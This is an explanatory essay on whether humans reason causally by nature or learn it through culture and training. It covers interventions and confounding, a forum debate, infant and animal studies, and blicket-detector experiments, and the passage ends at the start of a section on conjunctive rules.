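# Whether humans reason causally on their own or learn to through culture, experiment and training

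## Correlation, causation and the claim that culture separates them

Causal reasoning is the ability to work out what causes what, and to use the answer to explain events or change them. Someone who decides that the soup is salty because the lid came off the shaker is reasoning causally, and so is a doctor who stops a drug to see whether a rash clears. People often say that humans have this ability by nature, while machines only pick up correlations. In *Causality in the human niche*, a review for machine learning researchers, Lange and Kording (2025) take the claim about humans for granted, saying that people reason about causes instinctively, tell causal stories and pass them on. On a rival view, humans also mistake correlation for causation until they learn the difference through a culture of experiment and training.

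"Understanding causes" covers several abilities, and a person could have some without the others, so the terms need defining before the two views can be compared.

### Shorts, sun and ice cream

Two things are correlated when they vary together, so that one helps to predict the other. X causes Y when changing X would change Y. Two things can be correlated even when neither causes the other, as in the following example of an invented town.

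Half of the days there are sunny. People wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and on 20% of other days. They buy ice cream on 60% of sunny days and on 10% of other days, and what they are wearing has no effect on this. For one typical resident, 100 days look like this:

| Kind of day | Days | Days with ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, shorts | 40 | 24 |
| Sunny, no shorts | 10 | 6 |
| Not sunny, shorts | 10 | 1 |
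| Not sunny, no shorts | 40 | 4 |

An observer who records clothes and purchases but not the weather finds ice cream purchases on 25 of the 50 days with shorts and on 10 of the 50 days without. In symbols, P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.50 and P(ice cream | no shorts) = 0.20, where the bar means "given that we see". Shorts are a good predictor of ice cream purchases, but a seller who handed out free shorts would not sell more ice cream. The sun is a confounder, a third factor that affects both clothes and purchases and so makes them correlate.

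An intervention sets a factor from outside, instead of observing the value it happens to take. Suppose the resident tosses a coin every morning and dresses accordingly. The coin has no connection with the weather, so half of the shorts days are now sunny, and the chance of ice cream on a shorts day is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. On days without shorts the sum is identical. The usual notation is P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = P(ice cream | do(no shorts)) = 0.35. With *x* for clothes, *y* for ice cream and *z* for weather, the two quantities are:

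P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Each sum runs over the kinds of weather, and the formulas differ only in the last term. Seeing shorts is evidence of sun, so the first formula weights the sunny days at 0.8. Putting shorts on is no evidence about the sky, so the weight stays at 0.5. (The formula for do(x) works here because the weather is the only confounder.)

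A causal graph is a diagram of factors joined by arrows from cause to effect. In this town, one arrow runs from sun to shorts and another from sun to ice cream, with none between shorts and ice cream. Intervening on shorts means erasing the arrow that leads into them. The observer who ignored the weather cannot tell this graph from two others, one in which shorts put people in a holiday mood and so cause them to eat ice cream, and one in which eating ice cream makes people change into shorts. With suitable numbers, all three graphs yield exactly 25 in 50 and 10 in 50. The coin-toss experiment would rule out the holiday-mood graph, under which do(shorts) would give 0.50. Separating the other two would take another experiment, on ice cream.

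Recording the weather would also help, without an experiment. On sunny days the resident buys ice cream 60% of the time whether or not they wear shorts, and on other days 10% of the time, so the correlation between shorts and ice cream disappears once the weather is held fixed. But the observer needs a reason to choose the weather as the thing to hold fixed. If wearing shorts had increased ice cream purchases by leading the resident to walk home past the kiosk, holding the route fixed would have hidden that effect.

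More data of the same kind would not help. A million days of clothes and purchases would only give more precise estimates of the same two figures, 0.50 and 0.20. Lange and Kording give the example of students who spend the least time on problem sets and tend to get the highest grades, though nobody should tell a struggling student to work less. They argue that solving the problem takes either expert knowledge about which causal models are plausible or a different kind of data, such as data from interventions. Correlations of this sort also change from place to place. In a town where nine days in ten are sunny and habits are otherwise the same, the figures for shorts and no shorts become 0.59 and 0.45. The gap falls from 0.30 to 0.14, even though shorts have no effect on purchases in either town.

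Any two quantities that drift steadily over time will be strongly correlated, even without a confounder. *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation*, an online discussion, gives an example in which the Moon is receding from the Earth while the Andromeda galaxy approaches the Milky Way, so the two distances have a strong negative correlation. The discussion also covers causes that have almost no correlation with their effects, which is common in control systems. A good thermostat runs the boiler harder on cold days and keeps the room at 20 degrees, so a plot of boiler output against room temperature would be flat, and someone looking at it might conclude that the boiler does nothing.

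### From Hume to intervention

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume questioned how anyone gets beyond correlation. When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the first arrive and the second depart, but we do not see the strike *make* the second ball move. Experience gives us only one event after another, many times over. Hume argued that after enough repetitions the mind moves by habit from one event to expecting the next, and we mistake that felt transition for a causal bond between the events themselves. A related idea in modern psychology is associative learning, which means learning that one event predicts another without representing what would happen under intervention. Hume thought animals had the same habits, so on his account nobody needed schooling to acquire them. Some later philosophers held that causation simply is regular association, which the example of the shorts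 makes hard to believe. Others held that a cause must be linked to its effect by a continuous path through space and time.

On the interventionist account, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out around 2000, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Pearl supplied the mathematics of graphs and the do( ) notation, and Woodward the philosophical account of what an intervention is. An intervention need not involve a person, as some critics fear. A gust of wind counts if it sets X and affects Y only through X. Critics also object, correctly, that "sets" is already a causal word, so the definition does not reduce causation to anything simpler. This matters little to psychologists, because the definition still gives them a test they can run on a toddler or a statistician, which is whether the person expects *doing* x to have the same consequences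 as *seeing* x. Lange and Kording make the same distinction, counting as causal any model that separates an agent's actions from its observations.

### An argument on LessWrong

In 2022, commenters on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, disputed whether people pass that test unaided. They were responding to a post about AI systems trained on fixed collections of text. In remarks gathered in *All of Owain_Evans's Comments + Replies*, the AI researcher Owain Evans replied, in part, that he thought most of his own ability to infer causes came from passive learning, which uses data the learner did nothing to produce. He knew his science from books and papers and had not run the controlled experiments himself.

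Another commenter disagreed, arguing that humans are agents and that babies start experimenting at once by dropping things, throwing their limbs about and testing how far their parents will let them go. The commenter conceded that these are not randomised trials and do not remove every confounder, but said that trying something different in a nearly identical situation comes close.

Evans granted that his remark had been speculative, then made a bolder claim. He argued that the modern understanding of causality took centuries of intellectual work, even if it looks obvious now, and that spurious causal inference "seems ubiquitous among humans" who have not acquired it through reading or explicit training. He added that dropping things teaches basic physics but has less to do with probabilistic relations among three or more variables.

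The ice cream town has three variables and a lot of chance, and its numbers support him on this narrower point. A dropped spoon falls every time, so a baby needs only a few drops to learn that it will. Someone who chose their clothes by coin toss would need some seventy or eighty days, and a written tally that an infant can't keep, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as 0.50 against 0.20.

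Elsewhere in the thread, the AI researcher David Krueger doubted that language models, AI systems that learn by predicting text, would learn causal abstractions robustly. Evans replied that human causal reasoning is itself partly explicit, and that quick intuition is no better at sophisticated causal inference than at long exact calculation. Another commenter agreed and went further, writing that we accept nearly everything we know about science and causality on trust from experts and books. Someone replied that humans have intuitive theories of causality, comparable to their intuitive physics, that contribute a great deal to human learning.

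The participants argued from introspection and everyday examples, and they were partly talking about different things, knowledge of causal facts and the capacity to reason causally. Almost everybody who knows that the Moon causes the tides learned it from someone else. But to learn it from a book, a reader must already have some idea of what "causes" means. So the fact that people get a lot of causal knowledge by reading doesn't show where they got the capacity to reason with it.

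### Three claims about culture

"Culture" also had two senses in that argument. In the broad sense it means the ordinary social learning found in every human group, as when a child watches her father turn a tap, hears that the ice made the step slippery, or is told not to touch the stove because it will burn her. In the narrow sense it means specific practices of experiment and training, such as control groups, randomisation and courses in statistics, which are recent and which most people who ever lived did without. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses the term "cognitive gadget" for a way of thinking inherited through social learning rather than genes, which requires culture only in the broad sense. Evans's "explicit training" is culture in the narrow sense. Evidence that children learn causes from their parents is therefore not evidence that they need experimental methods or formal training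 to reason causally.

With the two senses apart, it is possible to state three claims of different strength.

The **strong cultural claim** is that without cultural practices of experiment and training, humans only track correlations. It fails if people with no such training regularly treat doing as different from seeing, even in simple cases, so very young children are an obvious group to test. *One- and Two-Year-Olds Grasp That Causes Must Precede Their Effects* (2023) reports experiments in which toddlers saw one action, then a dispenser releasing a sticker, then another action. Both actions went with the sticker, so a learner who only counted what occurs together would have no reason to prefer either. When their turn came, the toddlers mostly tried the action that had preceded the sticker, even when it was further from the dispenser. In a version where both actions came before the sticker,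 they mostly chose the later one, so they were not simply copying the first action they saw. A defender of the strong claim can answer that associative learning is also sensitive to order, since only earlier events are useful for prediction. The result therefore counts against the crudest form of the claim, in which untrained learners ignore order, but does not rule out this associative explanation.

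*Constructing causal stories* tested whether adults predict events by building a causal model of the situation or by learning a direct mapping from its features to the outcome. Across three experiments, people's false memories, wrong predictions and guesses about new situations all fitted the causal-model account better. This is good evidence that adults do more than associate. But adults in psychology experiments have usually been to school, so the results are weak evidence about whether they would reason this way without schooling.

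The strong claim would be supported if untrained people failed at the simplest distinctions between doing and seeing, and training repaired the failure. Errors in causal judgment are not enough, even if they are common. In the illusion of causality, for example, people judge that one thing causes another when the data show no relation. *Illusory or normative?* tested this with a task about a medicine and recovery from a disease, and asked participants why some patients got better *without* the medicine. They suggested stronger immunity or a milder case. They then rated those hidden causes as less likely to be present in patients who had taken the medicine and recovered, and the participants who credited the treated patients' recoveries to the medicine alone rated it as most effective. Their assumption about the hidden causes may well be wrong, but someone who only tracked correlations would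 have no reason to make it. Lange and Kording likewise describe people as so drawn to causal explanation that they will attribute causes wrongly to get a workable model, which is nearly the opposite of the failure that the strong claim describes.

According to the **moderate cultural claim**, humans learn simple causes unaided but develop general causal reasoning through language and other people. General causal reasoning covers not only the effects of one's own actions but also what other people bring about and events in which nobody acts. Humans certainly differ from other animals in ways that culture could explain. Goddu and Gopnik (2024) note in *The development of human causal learning and reasoning* that many animals share children's ability to control their movements and act effectively, and fewer share their ability to change their surroundings in targeted ways. Only humans develop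 abstract theories and advanced technology and imagine alternative pasts. The moderate claim would be stronger if children's causal reasoning broadened when they acquired causal language, or differed with how the people around them talk and teach. It would be weaker if children reasoned in the general form before they had much language, or if animals with no comparable culture did so too.

Even if children began to reason causally only late in development, that alone would not show that they learned to do so from culture. Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum propose that the framework of causal graphs and interventions might be an intuitive theory that each child learns very early from evidence, using more basic mental resources. If so, causal reasoning is learned but does not depend on culture in particular. Supporters of the cultural claim therefore have to show what children learn from, as well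 as that they learn.

The **weak cultural claim** is that causal reasoning is native, and culture supplies only the methods for handling confounded data. Its supporters expect people everywhere to understand simple causes, as in the spoon example, and to struggle with confounded data, as in the ice cream example. They expect training to improve only the second. If untrained people controlled for confounders spontaneously, even the methods would depend less on culture than the claim supposes. Evidence that people need others in order to grasp simple causes would instead favor the moderate claim. Evans's remark about ubiquitous error sounds like the strong claim, but once he had allowed that dropping things teaches a child physics, his position was close to the weak one. On that reading, he and the commenter with the babies could both be right.

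## What infants and animals grasp without being taught

The toddlers in the sticker experiment were one or two years old, which is old enough to have heard a lot of talk about causes. To find out how much causal understanding comes before language and teaching, psychologists study younger babies and animals. Neither can answer questions, so psychologists rely on where they look, what they approach and what else they do, and disagree about how to interpret much of this evidence.

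### Seeing one thing push another

In the 1940s the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed people films of simple moving shapes. Square A slides towards a stationary square B. A stops when it touches B, and B moves off at once. Psychologists call this a launching display. Viewers say that A made B move. *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons* explains that this impression disappears if there is a pause before B moves or a gap between the squares.

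Michotte agreed with Hume that careful analysis of such a scene finds only a succession of movements. According to *The perception of Causality in Infancy* (Saxe and Carey, 2006), he thought this was a reasonable answer to a question about knowledge but a poor answer to the psychological question of where the impression of causation comes from. The impression can be wrong, because nothing on the screen pushes anything. If an editor deleted A from the film, B would move exactly as before. So seeing a launch is different from knowing what would happen if someone intervened, and a baby could see the launch without knowing this.

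In 1987 the psychologists Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble tested whether six-month-olds see launches as adults do. Babies look less and less at a film that keeps repeating, and look longer again when they notice a change. Some of the babies watched a red brick launch another brick until they lost interest. Others watched a similar film in which the second brick moved only after a delay. Leslie and Keeble then played each group its film backwards. *Infants' Physical World* illustrates the design with drawings. Both reversals changed the direction of movement, but reversing the launch also swapped the roles, so the brick that had been hit now did the hitting. The babies who saw the reversed launch regained more interest than those who saw the reversed delay. If the babies had registered only the direction of movement, the two reversals should have interested them equally.

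The ability is narrow at first. In later experiments, seven- and eight-month-olds noticed when the second object moved off at a right angle to the first object's path. Adults still see the collision as triggering that movement. But the babies did not react when the experimenters swapped the objects' roles in these films, so there is no sign that they saw the collision as a cause.

By six months a baby has watched many things bump into each other. In *The cradle of causal reasoning*, Elena Mascalzoni, Regolin and Simion (2013) therefore tested newborns. The newborns preferred watching a launch to watching a delayed launch, or a film with the same two movements in the opposite order. The preference depended on a continuous path from one object to the other. The researchers concluded that humans have an early and "possibly innate" mechanism for detecting physical causes. A simpler explanation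 is that newborns like continuous movement, and a launch has more of it than the other films. *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons* describes the newborns' preference as this kind of attentional bias.

Even newborn babies have some visual experience before they can be tested, but chicks can be hatched in darkness so that the first moving object they see is in the experiment. Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010), in *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*, showed such chicks some objects that started moving by themselves and others that moved only when something hit them. The chicks preferred to be near the objects that moved by themselves, so they could tell the two kinds of movement apart without earlier visual experience. This preference may help a chick find its mother, and it doesn't require any idea of what an agent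 is. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* cites several experiments in which a self-started movement was neither necessary nor sufficient for human infants to treat an object as having a goal. Five-month-olds do draw some conclusions from such movement, though. After seeing a box move by itself, they were not surprised when it reversed direction or stayed still when hit, but they were surprised when an inert box did either.

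Babies are sensitive to contact in human actions even earlier. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed three-month-olds a person reaching for an object that changed when touched. The babies looked longer at inefficient reaches than at efficient ones. This difference disappeared when a short gap in space and time separated the action from the change, just as gaps remove the impression of launching in adults.

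### Core knowledge or skilled prediction

One reading of these results is that infants have core knowledge, a small set of inborn concepts that includes object, agent and cause. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, credit six-month-olds with a rich understanding of how one object sets another in motion by hitting it. Supporters also point to films of impossible events. Babies between four and nine months old, and in one experiment at two and a half months, look longer when an object seems to hang in mid-air or pass through another object than when it behaves normally. On this view, they look longer because they already know some general laws about objects and are surprised to see them broken.

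The rival reading is that babies are very good at learning which events usually go together, and look longer at unusual combinations. Goddu and Gopnik's review gives some evidence for this. Babies are surprised at four months when a tall object disappears behind a short one, but it takes until about seven months for them to be surprised when it disappears inside a short container. A baby with a general principle about size should manage both at once, while one who learns about screens and containers separately might well learn one before the other. Infants can also learn fairly complex patterns. By eight months, but not at five, they can learn from a sequence of pictures that C follows A but not B, even though A and B have often appeared together.

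Babies' expectations also seem to have little influence on what they do later. When an object drops behind a screen that hides a shelf, four-month-olds look longer if the object turns up below the shelf, as if it had fallen through. But two-year-olds who watch the same drop search for the object underneath the shelf. Defenders of core knowledge reply that the toddlers temporarily forget what they know. This is possible, but it makes core knowledge harder to test, because a child's failure to act on the knowledge no longer counts against the theory.

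Expectation and action are more closely linked at eleven months. Infants saw a hand push either a ball down a ramp, which then seemed to pass through a solid wall, or a toy car off a surface, which then seemed to float. When they got hold of the toys, infants who had seen the ball banged it more than they dropped it, and those who had seen the car did the opposite, so their actions fitted the particular surprise. Goddu and Gopnik point out that a hand started every event, so the infants may have been learning what people can do with objects rather than about objects in general.

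The chicks are hard to explain if all of this comes from experience, because they had none. But they showed only a preference for one kind of movement, which is much less than a concept of cause. The reversed launch is better evidence of a concept, but it comes from babies with six months of experience. Nobody has yet found this richer ability in a creature as inexperienced as the chicks.

Culture has no role in either reading, but the second fits the strong cultural claim because, on that reading, babies only track regularities. To counter the second reading, a defender of early causal understanding needs evidence about what babies do as well as where they look.

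### Learning by acting

If an experimenter ties a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile overhead, the baby soon learns which movements make the mobile move. Babies can do this by three months and perhaps by one month. They also seem to look for such connections when they have no other reason to want the result. The LessWrong commenter who said that babies start experimenting at once was therefore partly right.

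Babies struggle to apply what they learn to new situations. Goddu and Gopnik report that if the experimenter moves the ribbon to the other foot, or puts the baby in slightly different surroundings, the baby has to learn the connection again. Later skills are also narrow at first. By one estimate, infants need about ten months of practice to learn to use a spoon, including where to grip it and which way up to hold the bowl. Those who can feed themselves do much worse when they try to feed a teddy bear. Before about nine months, infants often don't realise which end of a rake will bring a toy closer.

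Goddu and Gopnik use two dimensions to describe such limits. The first runs from knowledge tied to a particular context to knowledge of general relations. The second is who or what does the causing. First-person causal understanding covers the effects of one's own acts, third-person understanding covers the effects of others' acts, and impersonal understanding covers the effects of events in which no one acts. In their example, an animal might expect fruit to fall when it shakes the branches itself, when another animal shakes them, or when the wind does. The two dimensions are independent. Following a moving object with the eyes requires no action on the object, but it is a very specialised skill. A dog that barks to be let out may learn to bark for food, walks and attention too, and still know only what its own barking does.

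The baby's knowledge of the mobile is at the low end of both dimensions because it is first-person and tied to one foot in one place. Goddu and Gopnik still count it as causal because kicking is an intervention. They do not count a dog's learning that the sound of a key means its owner is home, because the dog is only predicting one event from another.

Someone who holds the strong cultural claim could object that the baby has merely associated kicking with movement. The experiment can't rule this out. No confounder moves both the foot and the mobile, so P(mobile moves | kick) equals P(mobile moves | do(kick)), and a baby who tracks only correlations between its own acts and what follows will reach the right causal belief. To find out whether a learner distinguishes doing from seeing, an experimenter needs a case in which the two should lead to different expectations.

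### Rats at a lever

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) set up a case of this kind in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*. Their first experiment used 32 rats (*Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats*, 2006). On some training trials, a light flashed for ten seconds and then a tone sounded. On others, the light flashed and then sugar water arrived. If the rats thought the light caused both the tone and the food, their causal graph had one arrow from light to tone and another from light to food, the same shape as the graph of sun, shorts and ice cream. When they heard the tone, they should then have inferred that food was coming.

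For the test, the experimenters put a lever the rats had never seen into the chamber. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone. The other rats had levers that did nothing, and each heard the tone whenever a partner in another chamber pressed a lever. The experimenters counted how often the rats poked their noses into the food niche while the tone was on.

A rat that reasoned from the graph would search less after producing the tone itself, because P(food | do(tone)) is lower than P(food | tone), whereas a rat that simply associated the tone with food would search equally often in both conditions. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, compare this to pressing one's own doorbell, after which the chime is no longer good evidence of a visitor. The rats that had pressed did search less. Pressing made no difference in two other conditions, as causal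 reasoning would predict. In one, the sound was a click that had always come together with food. In the other, the tone had come before the light and the light before the food, so the rats could take the tone to be an indirect cause of food.

The rats had learned about the light, the tone and the food only by observation. In *Rational Rats*, Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011) agree that associative theories can explain why an animal treats seeing and doing differently after learning from both. But they say such theories can't explain why an animal that has only observed still expects something different when it acts.

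Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, repeated two of the experiments and proposed a simpler explanation, response competition, in which a rat busy pressing the lever has less time to search the food niche. They found that lever pressing was high where searching was low, and that pressing reduced searching in the click condition, contrary to the causal account. In the part of their data that matched the original test, the reduction was clear for the click but not significant for the tone, the reverse of the 2006 result.

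Blaisdell and Waldmann replied that if the lever got in the way, the rats that pressed most should have searched least, but the data from both laboratories showed no significant relation between the two. They could not say why the click results differed. They also cited Leising, Wong and colleagues (2008), in *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats*, who replaced the lever press with an unfamiliar sound just before the tone. The rats went on searching as usual, as if only their own action could account for the tone. Pressing also reduced searching the first time a rat produced the tone, before ordinary conditioning would have had time to work. But neither finding excludes response competition, because a sound does not physically keep a rat from searching, and pressing a lever could do so from the first press.

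Bowers and Timberlake ran 20 rats through a similar procedure and recorded their behaviour every tenth of a second, including before the tone. They also found that rats searched less during a tone they had produced themselves. In the ten seconds before the tone, however, the same rats had searched more than their partners, by nearly as large a margin. Bowers and Timberlake explain this by the way rats feed. A hungry rat noses around for food, then grabs and bites anything about the size of prey, such as a lever. If they are right, a rat that has just seized the lever is at a peak of feeding motivation, whereas on the causal account it has stopped expecting food. Rats whose levers did nothing showed much the same rise and fall in searching around each touch of the lever, although they had produced no tone to reason about. Response competition also fitted the data badly. In one version, the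 rats would need about 14 seconds to turn from the lever to a food trough within easy reach.

Bowers and Timberlake also found a problem in the original reasoning. The rats could see that the light was off during the test. If the light is the common cause of the tone and the food, a rat that knows the light is off can learn nothing about food from the tone, just as people's clothes don't help predict whether they will buy ice cream once you know the weather. So a rat with that causal graph should not have expected food in either condition.

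They conclude only that this theory of causal reasoning in rats fails, not that rats are incapable of it. Their own experiment left out the two extra conditions, so it can't settle the other laboratories' disagreement about them. For now, the rat experiments are weak evidence that untrained animals distinguish doing from seeing, and certainly too weak to support a conclusion about humans.

### Floppy sticks and a puzzle box

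Chimpanzees use tools in the wild but have trouble with some very simple ones. In experiments that Goddu and Gopnik describe, someone waves two sticks to show a chimpanzee that one is rigid and the other floppy. When the chimpanzee then needs a stick to pull in food, it doesn't reliably choose the rigid one and often tries the floppy one many times. Goddu and Gopnik take this to mean that chimpanzees don't understand that rigidity matters. Blaisdell and Waldmann object that tests like this require knowledge of physical mechanisms. An animal may know little about sticks and still grasp the difference between a cause and something that merely accompanies an effect. Apes do better in some other tasks. They use a trail of yogurt drips to infer where yogurt is hidden, but only if the drips appeared after someone hid it.

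New Caledonian crows make hooked tools in the wild and do well on several physical problems. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm*, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) gave them tubes of water with food floating out of reach, which the crows could raise by dropping in stones. The crows chose tubes of water over tubes of sand, and sinking objects over floating ones. They failed when they had to consider the tube's width, or when a hidden connection between two tubes meant that a stone dropped into one raised the water in the other. Jelbert and colleagues call this understanding "sophisticated, but incomplete" and compare it to that of children aged five to seven. However, crows don't drop stones into water until experimenters train them to.

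Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014), in *Of babies and birds*, tested whether crows and two-year-olds could watch an effect and then invent an action to produce it. They used a transparent box with a platform inside and six holes in its sides. A block that fell through the right hole landed on the platform, tipped it and released a reward, which was meat for the crows and a marble for the children. In some trials the block sat on a ledge inside the box with bait attached, and a crow or child who pulled at the bait accidentally knocked the block onto the platform and saw what happened. In the other trials the block lay in front of the box without bait. To get the reward, the crow or child had to pick up the block and put it through the right hole. Nobody had shown them this action, and it was different from the pulling and pushing that had worked before.

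Five crows had 100 trials each with the block in front of the box, and none ever put it in. They quickly learned to push the block off when it was on the ledge, and after a while they stopped bothering with it when it wasn't. Crows are physically able to do the task, because three others learned it when the experimenters rewarded each small step, which took about 112 trials on average. Of the 22 children, 16 succeeded. One did so before seeing the block fall, and the others needed about six trials of both kinds combined. Some may have succeeded by trial and error, since 5 of the 14 successful children in the detailed analysis had first tried a wrong hole. The other nine tried the right hole first, far more than chance would predict with six holes.

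In an earlier experiment, crows pushed down a platform with their beaks to get food, then dropped a stone on the platform when they could no longer reach it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that crows can learn from an interaction involving their own bodies, but not from one they only see between two other objects. They acknowledge that five birds is a small sample. The reply *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all* argued that the conclusion was premature because the method and the definition of an intervention were flawed, and that earlier experiments with crows should be interpreted differently. But Taylor (2020) reviewed later work and found growing evidence that these crows do not reason about causal mechanisms they cannot observe.

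### How much of the strong claim survives

The behavior of the two-year-olds at the puzzle box is the best evidence here against the strong cultural claim. An animal that only associates its own actions with rewards would keep pushing at the ledge, as the crows did. One that only associates events with each other might expect a marble whenever the block hit the platform, but would have no reason to pick up the block. Most of the children used what they had seen to choose a new action, and nobody had trained them in experimental method. So even without such training, humans can do more than track correlations. The evidence from younger babies is less decisive, because a good enough associative learner could also learn to kick a mobile, and might have learned to expect the launching brick to come first.

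These findings don't weaken the moderate claim. By age two, children have lived among people who talk, handle tools and show them how things work. The crows had grown up without any of this, but they also have very different brains, so comparing them with children can't separate the effects of culture from those of biology. The children had also set the block in motion themselves, even if by accident, so their success doesn't show that they could learn a cause from events in which no one acted. Goddu and Gopnik place that ability at about age four.

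Evans's narrower point about chancy relations among several variables also survives, because the mobile and the platform, like a dropped spoon, worked every time.

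## How young children infer causes from evidence

The two-year-olds at the puzzle box only had to think about one block and one platform. In everyday life, an event usually has several possible causes, and children have to work out which of them matter. To study how children do this, psychologists use a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. The experimenter tells the child that the blocks that set it off are called "blickets" and look no different from other blocks. Children have never seen a blicket before, so their conclusions must come from what they see in the experiment and from general assumptions they bring to it.

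Alison Gopnik, David Sobel and two colleagues published some of the first of these experiments in 2001. In one pattern, one block set off the machine alone, another did nothing alone, and the two together set it off. Children aged two, three and four tended to reject the block that had failed alone, even though the machine had also gone off with that block on it. Three- and four-year-olds also used the evidence when the experimenters asked them to make the machine stop.

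An associative learner could do equally well, because the machine had failed with one block and never with the other. Psychologists therefore needed a pattern of evidence for which counting and causal inference give different answers.

### One inference, step by step

Suppose each block has a one-in-three chance of being a blicket, whatever the other blocks are, and the machine plays if and only if at least one blicket is on it. Tenenbaum and Griffiths, in *Theory-Based Causal Inference*, call this rule for the machine the activation law. For two new blocks, A and B, there are four possible causal graphs, depending on which blocks have an arrow to the machine. Bayesian inference means starting with a probability for each graph, ruling out the graphs that conflict with what happens, and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

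| Possibility | Before any test | After A and B together set it off | After A alone also sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is a blicket | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 2/9 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Only B | 2/9 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Both | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| **Chance that B is a blicket** | **1/3** | **3/5** | **1/3** |

The bottom row adds "only B" and "both" to give the probability that B is a blicket. This probability rises when A and B set off the machine together. It returns to its starting value when A sets off the machine alone, even though B is not on the machine during that test, because A now accounts for the music both times. This is explaining away, which means believing less in one possible cause of an effect after learning that another cause was present. More generally, if *p* is the share of blocks that are blickets, the probability for B goes from *p* to 1/(2 − *p*) and back to *p*.

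The best-known model of associative learning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, instead gives each block a strength that starts at zero. After a test, every block on the machine gains a fixed fraction of the gap between the outcome (1 for music) and the total strength of the blocks present. With a fraction of 0.3, A and B both rise to 0.30 when they set off the machine together. When A then sets it off alone, A gains 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) and reaches 0.51. B stays at 0.30 because only blocks that are present can change.

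Later associative models let an absent block lose strength, so a fall in B's rating doesn't rule out every associative model. But the Bayesian account also predicts that B's final rating should depend on how common blickets are. After the same tests, B should end at 1/6 if two blocks in twelve are blickets, and at 5/6 if ten are. In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues consider whether an associative model could start each block at a suitable strength, but object that this doesn't explain how the learner would find that strength. Such a model also can't distinguish a world where every block works a tenth of the time from one where a tenth of the blocks work every time.

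The calculation describes which conclusions the evidence supports, given certain assumptions. It does not specify how four-year-olds reach those conclusions, and nobody supposes that they do fractions in their heads.

### Three-, four- and five-year-olds at the detector

Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik tested both predictions in 2004. As Griffiths and colleagues describe it, three- and four-year-olds saw blocks A and B set off the machine together twice, and then saw A set it off alone. They often said that A was a blicket and B was not. In a comparison trial, C and D set off the machine together twice, and then C alone failed to set it off. The children said that D was the blicket. B and D had each been on the machine twice, and music had played both times, so a tally of each block's own successes could not explain why the children judged them differently.

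To test the second prediction, the experimenters first placed twelve identical blocks on the machine. For some children, two of the blocks activated it, and for others, ten did. In *Domain-Specific Causal Knowledge and Children's Reasoning about Possibility*, Sobel (2011) reports that four-year-olds called B a blicket about 80% of the time when blickets were common and about 20% when they were rare. Three-year-olds called B a blicket about 80% of the time in both cases, as one would expect if they went by its association with the music.

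Sobel thinks the three-year-olds were able to infer but didn't know that something stable about a blicket makes the machine play. To a child who doesn't assume this, A might have failed to work the first time, and B might have been responsible. To test this, Sobel and a colleague gave the machine cardboard eyes, called it Mr. Blicket, and told three-year-olds, who already understand a fair amount about what people want, that it lit up for things it liked. When Mr. Blicket liked most blocks, 93% of the children said he liked B, compared with only 44% when he liked few. When the experimenters said instead that he lit up for things he was *thinking about*, which children of this age understand less well, the figure for the rare condition rose back to 72%. So three-year-olds could use the base rate if the story gave them a reason to expect a stable cause.

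A child could also get B right in a simpler way, by noticing that the tests don't settle whether B is a blicket and then guessing from how common blickets are. Tenenbaum and Griffiths designed an experiment with adults to rule out this shortcut. A and B set off the machine together, then A and C did. No block is now certain to be a blicket, but A is the most likely, because if it isn't one, B and C must both be. If one block in three is a blicket, the probability that B is one should fall from 3/5 to 5/11, whereas the shortcut would give 1/3. In the experiment, where blickets were rarer, adults' ratings of B fell part of the way to the base rate, much as the model predicted. But the participants were adults, so four-year-olds may still have used the shortcut.

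Other researchers doubt that four-year-olds explain away at all. Beaton and Benton (2024), in *Dancing on the ceiling*, point out that comparing B with D can't show whether children lowered their opinion of B or raised their opinion of D. A fairer comparison is with a pair of blocks that set off the machine together before an unrelated third block sets it off alone. McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues used different controls from those used in 2004 and found the effect in children aged five to six but not in four-year-olds. In Beaton and Benton's study, five-year-olds showed the effect consistently, and their answers mostly fitted a Bayesian model. Four-year-olds' answers mostly fitted an associative model, and they lowered their opinion of B only after learning that two blickets fill a meter on the machine further than one does.

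That training makes the problem much easier. If A alone fills the meter as far as A and B together, B can't be a blicket, and children don't need to weigh probabilities. Without the training, the expected drop in the probability that B is a blicket is modest (from 3/5 to 1/3 in the worked example), and Beaton and Benton could easily have missed it with 26 four-year-olds spread over three conditions. Their criticism also doesn't apply to the experiment with rare and common blickets, because both groups saw the same test. Still, averages may hide differences in how children reason. In *Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability*, van Schijndel, Huijpen and colleagues (2018) found that differences among two- to five-year-olds came largely from the strategy each child used. It seems safe to say that children explain away by five, and that some do so earlier.

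### Rules that adults find harder

In the examples so far, one blicket is enough to activate the machine. Some machines need two things at once. A microwave oven, for example, runs only if it is plugged in and someone presses the button. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) asked whether people can learn which kind of rule a machine follows and apply it to new blocks.

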